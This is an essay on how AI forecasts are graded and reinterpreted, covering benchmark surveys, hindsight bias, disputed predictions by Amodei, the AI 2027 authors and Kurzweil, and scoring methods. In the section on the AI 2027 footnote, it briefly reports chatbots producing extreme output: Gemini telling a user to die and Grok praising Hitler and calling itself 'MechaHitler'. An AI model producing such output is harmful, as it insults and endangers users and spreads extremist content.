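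The forecasts tended to underestimate benchmark results and overestimate computing power and publications, and this difference was statistically significant. The forecasts that were too high were also too confident. Their outcomes fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, outcomes would have fallen between the 10th percentile and the median four times as often as below the 10th percentile.

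Prieto doubts that all these quantities are informative about AI. The computing questions included one on the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and some of which lack the graphics chips that AI uses. Counts of new papers over six months depend heavily on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT, so they can't show whether people made the same mistakes once AI had become a mass product.

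### Do forecasters underestimate benchmarks?

The AI Digest survey and the existential-risk tournament have nine results on AI tests, including the olympiad. Eight were better than forecasters expected, counting the narrow margins on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. The results are correlated, so this is weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI than eight of nine independent results would be. A fair coin tossed nine times gives eight or more heads only 2% of the time. But if each pair of results has a correlation of 0.3, the nine carry about as much information as two or three independent ones, and a fair coin gives three heads in three tosses one time in eight.

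Steinhardt's contest adds less evidence than it seems to, because MATH and MMLU also appear in the tournament. The LEAP result adds more, because it comes from a different test, panel and year. The Metaculus tournament supports the same conclusion with a larger set of questions. Together these collections make it likely that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress between 2020 and 2025, but by amounts that varied too much to use as a correction to the next forecast. The AI Digest respondents were close on most tests and overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified.

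Averaging the errors in forecasts of record scores will make forecasters look too cautious, even if they are too high as often as they are too low, because a record can rise but not fall. For example, when the best score on MATH was about 7%, a forecast of 12.7% could be too high by at most about 6 percentage points but too low by as many as 87.

Organisers also tend to ask about prominent tests that developers are trying to beat and that models haven't yet mastered. In Steinhardt's contest, progress on misleading pictures was slower than forecast, and progress there mattered less to companies selling chatbots. A survey of neglected tests might show that forecasters are too optimistic.

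### Are real-world effects slower than people expect?

AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern about AI but expected only about half the revenue that companies earned. The result on public concern, like the Metaculus tournament, fits the popular view that AI improves quickly on tests but affects the world slowly. The revenue result doesn't fit, even though revenue is a better measure of how much people use AI than publications or opinion polls. Epoch AI suggests that the respondents did worse outside benchmarks partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from, which would explain large errors in both directions.

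Public predictions show a much clearer bias towards expecting progress too soon. Taylor found that most of the predictions he checked for 2025 had overestimated AI's capabilities, and noted that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tracker of what it calls the loudest predictions, had settled five of its 11 forecasts. The olympiad gold forecast was correct. The other four, including the claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would write 90% of code, were wrong because they predicted too much too soon.

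These results are compatible with the surveys. A survey reports the median forecast of everyone who answers, while a tracker of famous predictions starts with claims that attracted attention, often because they were extreme. The forecasts also cover different subjects, and a model can improve on a programming test much faster than a hospital can replace its radiologists. Whether forecasters seem to expect progress too early or too late therefore depends on how their forecasts were chosen.

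### Who forecasts AI best?

AI experts did better than superforecasters on the tournament's AI questions, and probably in Steinhardt's comparison. But the Metaculus crowd, open to anyone, did at least as well as Steinhardt and better than both groups. On ForecastBench, the superforecasters expected AI to catch up earliest. The evidence supports only the claim that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated language models, perhaps because they knew less about what researchers were trying. Steinhardt notes that in the tournament's first stage, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had not foreseen the new record of about 50%.

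### Does short-range accuracy say anything about general AI?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, partly to learn whose longer-range forecasts deserve more weight. This depends on people who forecast well over a year sharing a view of the distant future, and so far they don't. In the existential-risk tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. That difference is tiny given that individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.39).

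Much of the disagreement is about what a high test score means. Epoch AI points out that one person may expect general AI late because she thinks test scores will rise slowly, while another may expect scores to rise quickly but reveal little about the ability to do real jobs. Epoch AI cites this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that general AI is decades away. A benchmark result that both people predicted can't settle their disagreement.

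The missing correlation is not strong evidence either. Only a few of the tournament's 38 resolved questions concerned AI, so the accuracy scores are a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI. Luck also strongly affects the scores, which pushes any correlation towards zero. A relationship could still appear as more questions resolve. A poor short-range record is a reason to doubt a forecaster's account of how AI is progressing now, and therefore any date for general AI based on it. A good record removes that doubt, but the trend might still stop or never lead to general AI.

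Differences between groups' benchmark forecasts can't be assumed to hold for distant dates either. In 2022, superforecasters expected slower progress on benchmarks than experts did. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they expected general AI slightly sooner. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

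The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' view by 9:1. If he hasn't, which both groups thought far more likely, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only about 1.09:1.

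## How do predictions get reinterpreted after the event?

If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that general AI exists, many of the superforecasters who gave this a 1% chance will probably remember a higher number, unless they check the tournament's records. People who know how something turned out overestimate how well they foresaw it, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This happens even when people are honest, and it makes arguments about what a forecast originally meant much harder to settle.

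*Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2016) traces research on hindsight bias to a study of US President Richard Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. In that study, *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974, published as a journal article in 1975), Fischhoff and Beyth asked students at two Israeli universities to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao Zedong or a joint space programme with the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to write down the probabilities they had given or, if they had forgotten, the ones they would have given at the time. The students then marked which outcomes they believed had happened.

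About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were several months apart, but the groups came from different classes, so the delay may not explain the whole difference. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the median answers. On that line, a probability of 20% was remembered as about 61%, though some of the medians rest on five answers or fewer. For events that had not happened, 57% of students remembered lower figures than they had given, which could easily be due to chance.

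The students' original forecasts had included some big surprises, since they believed that a tenth of the events they had rated at 0% had happened. Their remembered forecasts included hardly any surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that this stops people from learning. Someone who gave an event 30% but remembers saying 50% may decide to prepare next time for anything she rates at 50%, and she will again be unprepared when an event she rates at 30% happens.

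Making a forecast beforehand did little to protect the students from this bias. Another group, who had made no forecasts, estimated after the trips what they *would have* predicted, and their answers showed much the same bias. Unlike these students, public forecasters have reputations to defend.

### What experts say when a forecast fails

Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from experts on world politics, and asked many of them to explain themselves once the results were in. Most of those who had been wrong kept their theories. Their defences, which he catalogued in papers in the late 1990s and in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, carry over easily to AI:

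- The conditions were not met. A forecaster may have assumed that computing power would keep growing at the same rate, for example, and it didn't.
- Something from outside intervened, such as a war or an export ban.
- It almost happened.
- It will still happen, and only the date was wrong.
- The subject is too unpredictable for one outcome to prove anything.
- It was the right mistake to make, because underestimating the danger would have been worse.
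- The forecaster gave the outcome a low probability, and unlikely things sometimes happen.

Any of these defences can be true. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to become more authoritarian could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Experts' selective use of the defences is better evidence of bias. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, that experts often said their own failed forecasts had nearly come true, but almost nobody argued that people who had predicted something else deserved the same allowance. When Tetlock adjusted his scores to give the worst-performing experts credit for such defences, they still did worse than the others.

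Vague forecasters don't need a defence, because "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, as *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), which Tetlock co-wrote, points out. The paper also criticises forecasts that hold only if everything else stays equal, because that never happens outside a laboratory. A forecaster can avoid this second problem by naming the one or two conditions that matter, as METR did when it made its forecast of month-long projects depend on the trend continuing.

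### Would anyone have accepted that reading beforehand?

A forecaster who explains what she meant may be clarifying the forecast or rescuing it, and her words can be identical in both cases. The useful test is whether people would have accepted the same reading before they knew the outcome. Graders can't answer this by consulting their own memories, because that is the task on which Fischhoff and Beyth's second group did badly. They need evidence with a date on it:

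1. The grader writes out each reading as a separate question and works out how each would resolve.
2. She looks for signs, from before the outcome, of which one the forecaster meant. These could be a definition, a footnote, another remark in the same talk, or a correction sent to someone who had misquoted the forecast.
3. If there are none, she shows the original wording to people who don't know what happened and asks how they understand it.
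4. She applies her preferred reading to a rival's forecast. If she wouldn't accept it there, she shouldn't accept it here.

If the evidence still doesn't favour one reading, the tracker should publish both verdicts. Step 3 is difficult for famous outcomes because almost everyone has heard of them, so it is better to ask the tracker's readers before the deadline.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

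On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke at a Council on Foreign Relations event published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He said his company was finding that the world was perhaps three to six months from the point where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". In twelve months, he said, AI *may* be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what to build and how to design it. The 90 percent forecast came due by September 10. The twelve-month forecast can't be proved wrong, because Amodei said only that it may happen.

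In early 2026 Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the 90% forecast had come true at least in some places, including Anthropic. He also called it a weak criterion and said people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. Taylor had already marked the forecast "False in the relevant sense", adding that the number of lines of code, for example, was not a relevant metric.

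One of the two disagreements is about whose code Amodei meant. If AI writes 90% of the code at companies that produce a tenth of the world's code, and 20% of the code everywhere else, the forecast is exactly right for those companies, but the worldwide share is only 27%.

Whether a forecast about the share of code written by AI came true also depends on what counts as writing it. Suppose a team added 4,000 lines to its product in a month, half of them written by an AI. The AI also wrote 9,000 lines of test scripts that the team used once and deleted. AI wrote about 85% of all the code, but only 50% of what the team kept. Its share measured by effort could be lower still if the engineers wrote the hard parts themselves.

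Amodei has the better argument about what counts as writing code. Writing code ordinarily means producing its text, and he said in the same talk that people would still do the design. He made that remark before the outcome, and it fits a count of lines much better than a count of jobs. Taylor may be right that lines are a poor measure of how useful AI is to programmers, but that is a criticism of the forecast's importance and shouldn't decide whether it came true.

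His case is weaker on the question of whose code he meant. In his favour, he introduced the forecast as something his own company was finding, so listeners might have thought he meant software companies like Anthropic. But he was describing the world to an audience interested in policy, and he said "the code" without limiting it to any company. Few people in that room would have considered the forecast fulfilled if it came true only at a few enthusiastic companies. If he had said in March that he meant only those, the forecast would have attracted much less attention. He also more or less conceded that it hadn't happened generally by claiming success only in some places.

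The forecast as he made it was therefore wrong. The narrower claim about Anthropic may be right, but to check it, outsiders would need a count from September 2025 and the counting rules. An undated statement that "most of our code" comes from AI wouldn't be enough, because the share was rising quickly and the forecast was about a particular month.

In the same interview, Amodei said that the underlying technology had progressed about as he expected, give or take "a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a view of the whole decade. He didn't use it to excuse the 90% claim, for which it would be at least twice as long as the period that claim covered.

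### Was 2027 ever the forecast?

Many readers took the year in the title of *AI 2027* to be when the team expected superhuman AI. On launch day, co-author Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the answer to whether they really thought things would move this fast was "Sort of no". Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely, and because it "would be annoying to change". Other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

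The mode is the most likely year, and it comes before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% during 2027, 17% during 2028, 13% during 2029, and the rest later. Her mode is 2027, but her median is in the second half of 2029, and she thinks there is a 75% chance it won't arrive by the end of 2027.

In late 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model with later dates, and several newspapers reported that the authors had delayed their prediction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the project published in January 2026, names the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc*, the *Daily Mirror* and the *Washington Post*, and lists three kinds of error. Some reports implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some compared the old mode with a new median,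 or with the new model's output from median settings. Some attributed the dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although the default settings were Lifland's. By then, their medians for general AI were about four years apart.

Alexander's reading passes the test because he published it the same day the scenario came out. The reading also affects the score. If superintelligence doesn't arrive by the scenario's date, a 50% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.25, while Alexander's 80th percentile, which implies a chance of about 20%, would get 0.04.

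The newspapers had some excuse, though, because the title AI 2027 gives one year and no range, and the team kept it after their lead author had changed his median. In January they admitted that they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode "very prominently", and they added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. Even in August 2026, Lifland told AXRP that "we could debate" whether the scenario's timeline represented the median or the mode. He said that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they began, and that moving the story by a year or two would have been a lot of work. That is an understandable reason to leave the dates unchanged, but readers can't be expected to infer it from the title.

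The newspapers were also right that the forecast had become later, and mostly right that the change was large. Kokotajlo's median for general AI was 2028 in April 2025 and December 2030 in January 2026. If "2028" means the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project assumes, his median became about two and a half years later in nine months. Counting from the middle of 2027, the title year, gives three and a half years, so comparing a mode with a median exaggerated the delay by a year. A reader who learned only that the articles contained errors might wrongly conclude that his forecast had hardly changed.

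### "He got it all right"

Alexander used the launch to praise Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, predicted the next five years of AI. "He got it all right", Alexander wrote, then added "Okay, not literally all" and listed three misses. Kokotajlo had expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He had also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that didn't materialise. The last year and a half covered by the essay was still in the future when Alexander wrote.

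Two of these events came sooner than Kokotajlo expected, one by about a year and a half and the other by about three years, so neither miss shows that he exaggerated the pace of AI. The propaganda miss is more serious, because much of the essay is about how AI would change persuasion and politics online. Someone who read the essay mainly for its account of language models could call it remarkably accurate, but a reader more interested in its account of society would be less impressed.

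Alexander was more careful a few lines later, saying that the essay could pass for a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the intervening years. That is high praise for a forecast from 2021, and much easier to defend than "all right". But "all right" is more likely to spread, and Alexander had a reason to be generous, since he was introducing a sequel he had helped write. He listed three misses but didn't count the predictions that came true, so readers can't work out a hit rate.

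Knowing the outcome can lead readers to give the essay too much or too little credit. A reader in 2025 who knows about reasoning models and disappointing AI agents can read them into passages that meant something looser in 2021, which makes the essay look more accurate. The same knowledge can also make those developments seem inevitable, so predicting them looks like no achievement.

Thane (2025), a commenter on the essay, raised the second possibility. Thane found the essay "surprisingly prescient" about the long debate over whether language models really understand anything, the companies built on them that didn't quite work, and the trouble with agents. Thane found *AI 2027* ordinary in comparison, but had known little about the field in 2021 and asked whether a well-informed insider at the time would have found the essay just as ordinary.

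Kokotajlo replied that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI had thought it seemed about right. He attributed two thirds of the difference to how much Thane had learned since 2021, and one third to *AI 2027* being more cautious. If he remembers correctly, he mostly noticed what a small group already expected and wrote it down with dates, rather than predicting surprising things. He saw no great distinction between the two, because he thinks people make good predictions by paying attention to the right things early. But the distinction affects how much trust his next forecast deserves, because far more people now watch the same trends. His account of the insiders' reactions is also a memory from four years earlier, so messages from 2021 would be better evidence.

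### MechaHitler and the footnote

In its "Late 2025" chapter, *AI 2027* predicted that chatbots in real use would no longer misbehave in ways as extreme as in 2023 and 2024, when, for example, Google's Gemini told a user to die. A footnote explained that those incidents were interesting because users didn't seem to have prompted or encouraged them, and that in 2025 people would still be able to get AIs to say all sorts of things if they tried.

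In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". The AI Futures Project listed this as a potential counterexample and found it as extreme as the earlier cases. But it left open how much the incident should count, because users prompted some of the behaviour and some was autonomous.

The argument for excusing the prediction is that its footnote excluded incidents caused by users from the start. Users did provoke Grok, and some were clearly trying to make it say something outrageous. But xAI had just changed Grok's instructions, and the company later blamed that change for making it echo extremist posts. The footnote doesn't exempt incidents that a developer causes. The prediction was also that there would be *no* such incidents, so one sufficiently extreme post that nobody had encouraged would refute it, even if many others were the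 result of baiting. A grader could therefore judge the posts one at a time instead of classifying the whole episode, but would need archived copies because xAI deleted many of them.

The project could have defended the prediction better by pointing to the date. The prediction was for late 2025, but Grok's behaviour occurred in July, and the scenario has a separate chapter for the middle of the year. Readers would probably have accepted this distinction before the incident, since the project treats the chapter headings as dates when it grades the numerical predictions. On a strict reading, then, the incident doesn't contradict the prediction.

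The episode does count against the idea behind the prediction, which was that companies would have brought such failures under control in ordinary use. A large company had failed to do so only a few months before the predicted date. The prediction holds up better as worded than as intended. The scenario's prediction about Slack and Teams was weak as worded, but the idea behind it was right.

### When critics change the question

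Critics can also reinterpret a forecast, most simply by holding the forecaster to a stronger claim than he made. They treated what Amodei said about code as a claim about jobs, and *AI 2027*'s most likely year as a confident prediction. Both original forecasts also contained something to criticise, so the main effect of overstating them was to make them easier to refute.

People also reinterpret predictions by redefining a milestone once AI has reached it. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after IBM's Deep Blue had won a game against the world champion, he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He had a good reason to change his mind, and he said openly that he had done so, though people often mock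 this kind of retreat as moving the goalposts. A machine with no other abilities was playing superb chess, which was evidence that chess needs less general intelligence than he had supposed. A tracker should mark the 1979 forecast as wrong and accept the new view of chess. A critic who claimed never to have thought chess important would need to show something he wrote before the match.

Before the olympiad, Christiano made a separate forecast for the hardest problem, so after AI won gold he could fairly point out that no AI had solved that problem, the sixth. Someone who had called gold the decisive test and brought up the sixth problem only after AI won would be changing the question.

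Sceptics can protect themselves by recording their predictions early. The researcher Matthew Barnett, whose forecast Taylor records, wrote in 2025 that he expected *AI 2027* to look roughly correct "based on vibes" until around 2029. He also predicted that US economic growth would not exceed 15% in any year from 2025 to 2029, and that the share of Americans in the labour force would not fall by more than half. If he argues in 2028 that the scenario's early successes don't support its ending, nobody can accuse him of inventing the argument to explain them away. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage by the end of 2025. Taylor judged him correct, because AI could perhaps manage the reading comprehension task but not any four. Since the list was fixed in advance, Marcus also can't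 decide later that the tasks AI has solved were never difficult.

In 2023, Taylor gave a language puzzle that models couldn't solve and predicted that by 2025 they might solve that exact puzzle but would probably still fail at "something nearby that's easy for humans". She could easily have counted this prediction as correct, because with enough searching one can nearly always find a nearby puzzle that defeats a model. Instead, she marked it wrong and wrote that she had underestimated progress.

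### Which protections work?

The usual advice is to write predictions down. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the research, gives this advice and cites Fischhoff's 1982 remark that if people underestimate how much the past surprised them, they are testing their ideas too weakly and will find little reason to change them. A written record solves the memory problem, since a student who looks up her estimate of 20% won't go on believing that she said 61%. People can still disagree about what the words mean, as they did in most of the AI cases above, where both sides accepted the original wording.

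Deciding borderline cases in advance goes further, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does for Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic has said it expects powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research expects this forecast to be clearly false by the middle of 2027. It still expects very impressive systems by then, which might double the speed of research engineering inside AI companies and succeed more often than not at tasks that would take a skilled engineer a full day. Describing these systems now makes it harder to claim later that they are what Anthropic predicted, or to be so impressed by them that the original standard is forgotten.

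Redwood Research also anticipates two practical problems. If a company keeps its most powerful system to itself, outsiders may not be able to tell on time whether the forecast came true. Anthropic's statements also imply different probabilities, since "we expect" sounds like more than 50% while others sound less certain. It is best to ask Anthropic which probability it means before the date, because the company will have a strong reason to prefer the lower one if the forecast fails.

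The footnote in *AI 2027* shows the limits of this method. It correctly predicted that people would argue about user prompting, but it didn't cover a case that combined provocation with a developer's mistake. Forecasters can't list every case, but they will usually get most of the benefit by describing the two or three most likely near misses, and they can name someone to decide the rest.

Grading each prediction separately on letter and spirit preserves both kinds of information, provided that the grader checks the spirit of hits as carefully as that of misses. Suppose ten of twenty predictions are right to the letter. If the grader then finds that four of the ten misses were right in spirit, the score rises from 50% to 70%. If she checks the hits just as carefully and finds three that satisfied the wording but missed the point, the score falls to 55%. Graders are much more likely to examine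 the spirit of a miss, because nobody has a reason to complain about a hit. The safest rule is to calculate scores from the letter alone and print the verdict on spirit beside every prediction, including the hits.

A grader who judges a prediction by its spirit also has to give a reason. Taylor judged Gallagher's bet that people would mostly stop using Adam "partially correct", because a newer algorithm called Muon had become popular and developers had used it for two well-known models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5. This supports the spirit of the bet, which was that alternatives were about to catch on, but it doesn't show that most people had stopped using Adam. Gallagher called the result more mixed than he had expected. Because Taylor's reason is given, a reader can accept the evidence about Muon and still mark the bet as lost.

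Visible logs of revisions are the best protection against the claim that a forecast was right but early. That claim can be reasonable, and the AI Futures Project's pace multiplier in effect makes it precise by giving a new date that can also turn out wrong. A log shows how often a forecaster has already revised the date. Kokotajlo's median for general AI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, then moved later three times within a year, to 2028, the end of 2029 and the end of 2030.

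Such a log is only as reliable as the records behind it. Most of Kokotajlo's entries since late 2020 come with a quotation from the time. For 2018, the project found only an estimate of a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and guessed that this might correspond to a median of about 2070. The entry for November 2020 is about a "point of no return", which isn't quite the same event as general AI. The project discloses all of this, but people who see the graph without the notes miss it. Forecasters can also forget their reasons. Lifland's median moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and he writes that he forgets exactly why, though he suggests GPT-4 as a probable cause. If he had written down his reason at the time, he could now check whether it had held up.

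## Who should judge whether a forecast came true?

Amodei and Taylor disagreed about whether AI was writing 90% of the code, though both could read the same transcript. Amodei knew much more about what was happening inside Anthropic, but he had a reputation to protect. The people who know a forecast's subject best usually have a stake in the verdict, and people without a stake depend on what others choose to publish.

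| Grader | What it knows | What it stands to gain | How its errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster | The intended meaning, and often unpublished facts | Reputation, customers, investors | Readers compare the verdicts with the original wording |
| An opponent | The forecast's weak points | Winning the argument or the bet | The forecaster objects |
| A platform employee | The site's rules and earlier decisions | Little from either answer, though quick decisions save work | Users complain |
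| An outside panel | What its members have studied or can look up | Usually little, but members may hold strong views on AI | Members disagree with each other |
| A crowd of traders | Public evidence, and sometimes inside information | Money, if the voters also hold the contract | The losing side disputes the result |
| A language model | Its training data and the pages it finds | No money, but its developer may have a stake | People recheck a sample of its verdicts |

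When no published figure can answer a question, some question writers name a panel, or "resolution council", to give its best estimate of, for example, the share of 2023's work that AI has automated. Such an estimate may take weeks of research, and the panel has to stay together until the deadline. A panel doesn't help if its members know no more than the forecasters, as with the question of how much extinction risk a future AI model carries.

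### One grader and 32 milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers about 32 narrow tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for each task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", which AI Impacts defined as one of the best-resourced labs being able to do it in less than a year if it chose to. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) graded the median answers six and a half years after the survey.

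Outsiders can't observe what a lab could do if it tried, so instead of judging whether each task was "feasible", Levermore checked whether an AI had publicly done it by February 2023. He compared the results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey, which left a year for someone to do a task once it became feasible. This standard is practical, but it counts tasks that nobody attempted as failures. The surveyed researchers had given a 90% chance that AI would beat people at the mobile game *Angry Birds* within six years. No AI had done so by 2023, and Levermore thought this was mainly because no lab had seriously tried.

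He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened; the researchers had expected about nine. He calculated a Brier score of 0.19, using for each milestone the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed, or 10% if none had. If the researchers gave a task a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, he used 10%, although a straight line between the two points would give 24%.

Two of the ten successes were disputed because AI had reached the result but perhaps not by the specified method. One was labeled "write good Python code," but the actual task was much narrower. The system had to write code for quicksort, a standard sorting method, given only a description of what counts as a sorted list and some examples of quicksort sorting lists. OpenAI's Codex could write such code, but it had trained on large amounts of public code that included quicksort, so Zach Stein-Perlman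 of AI Impacts thought that language models shouldn't count.

Levermore replied that "given" meant what the system receives after training. He pointed to the milestone for the video game *StarCraft II*, in which the AI is "given" a video of the screen but may surely have trained on more than that. His reading treats the two milestones consistently, but it makes the examples of quicksort almost pointless, since the obvious reason to supply them is to test whether a system can work out the method for itself. Codex produced the right kind of code without showing that ability, so Stein-Perlman's reading fits the milestone's purpose better.

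Stein-Perlman had the same objection to "efficiently sort very large lists". Here Levermore could point to a specialised sorting program, not a language model, that sorted up to a billion numbers on average 3.4 times as fast as the standard routine in the programming language C++. Stein-Perlman accepted Levermore's judgement, though Levermore noted that nobody had tried to find faults in his reasoning.

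Within two days of publication, a reader who was preparing his own grading of the survey persuaded Levermore to change two other verdicts. *StarCraft II* went from met to not met because DeepMind's system had beaten 99.8% of players but not the very best. "Concisely explain its game play" went from not met to met after Levermore played Scrabble with ChatGPT and it explained its moves well. The total was still ten, but the Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21.

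The whole increase came from the verdict on explaining game play. The forecast for that milestone was 10%, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which raised the average over 32 milestones by 0.025. The verdict on *StarCraft II* had no effect because the forecast was 50%, which adds 0.25 to the total whether or not the milestone was met. Reversing the verdict on the Python milestone, which also had a 10% forecast, would bring the score back to 0.19. Reversing the verdict on sorting large lists would change nothing, because that forecast was 50%. A grader with limited time should therefore check most carefully the verdicts that contradict confident forecasts.

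A change of 0.025 is large compared with the researchers' lead over a simple benchmark. Giving every task the same 31% chance, the share that Levermore judged to have happened, would score 0.215. The researchers beat this benchmark by 0.027 before the changes and by only 0.002 afterwards, although nobody in 2016 could have known the 31% figure. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15. If all the doubtful cases were 10% forecasts, the researchers' score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34. The survey therefore can't show whether they forecast well until graders agree on more of the verdicts.

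Levermore published a table of his verdicts with reasons for each, so readers could challenge them one by one. Publishing data can also help others find clerical mistakes. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that AI experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this finding to an error in how they had built and read a spreadsheet, and both men agreed. Nobody had publicly corrected the error in the four years before that.

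### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions for 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 of them and marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* cites an earlier self-assessment by Kurzweil that covered only 108 predictions, with 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. The total depends partly on how the book's text is divided into separate predictions.

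In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong organised an independent check by dividing the same predictions into 172 statements and recruiting volunteers from two internet forums to rate each as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Eighteen people volunteered and nine returned ratings. Each worked through the statements in a different random order, so that nobody could pick the easy or interesting ones. One volunteer rated all 172, and another rated ten. A second group, on a site called Youtopia where volunteers earned points, chose which statements to rate.

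| | Kurzweil | Armstrong's nine volunteers | Youtopia volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements made | 147 | 531 | 204 |
| Correct or nearly so | 86% | 42% | 30% |
| Wrong or mostly wrong | 2% | 46% | 57% |
| Partly correct, or impossible to decide | 12% | 11% | 13% |

The gap between 86% and 42% is too large to be explained by a few hard cases. A small part of it comes from how Armstrong and Kurzweil divided the text. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One of the volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true, and complained that the second was trivial. Splitting the prediction gives it a score of 50%, even though it is wrong as a whole. Splitting can also hurt a forecaster, because four statements that depend on one failed technology count as four misses.

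Kurzweil also read his own words generously. He had predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and he marked this correct by counting music players and cameras as computers. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies, and he got close to a dozen by counting the printer on a person's desk and the separate processors inside one machine. Few readers of the book would have expected a printer to count, though Kurzweil knows better than anyone what he had in mind in 1999, and some of the devices he counted would have seemed like science fiction then.

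His category "essentially correct" covers predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. He argued that his critics had thought he was wrong by decades or centuries, so an error of a few years vindicated him. This is a fair reply to someone who said the technology would never arrive, but it is less helpful to anyone who used the book to plan for 2009. He had also predicted that a supercomputer could perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009, and he defended this on the grounds that IBM planned to start one in 2012. By his own account, IBM's machine would be nearly eight times as fast as the best one in existence when he wrote this defense.

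Forecasters can prevent this kind of argument by agreeing on rules with an opponent first. In 2002 Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under elaborate rules they negotiated. Neither man would be a good sole judge, but each had a reason to close loopholes that could help the other. Kurzweil accepts that he will lose the bet if a computer doesn't pass until 2033, even though he would still consider his view of the future "essentially correct".

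Armstrong's volunteers had biases of their own. *Assessing Kurzweil* reproduces their instructions, which gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but told them not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt. A prediction counted only if someone in 1999 could have used it to make better plans. These rules are sensible for testing whether a forecast was useful, but they lower a vague writer's score. One commenter suggested the volunteers might also have been unaware of technologies that already existed, and proposed showing them Kurzweil's evidence to see how many would change their minds. That comparison would have been difficult because only about a quarter of the ratings came with comments, and Armstrong didn't publish them.

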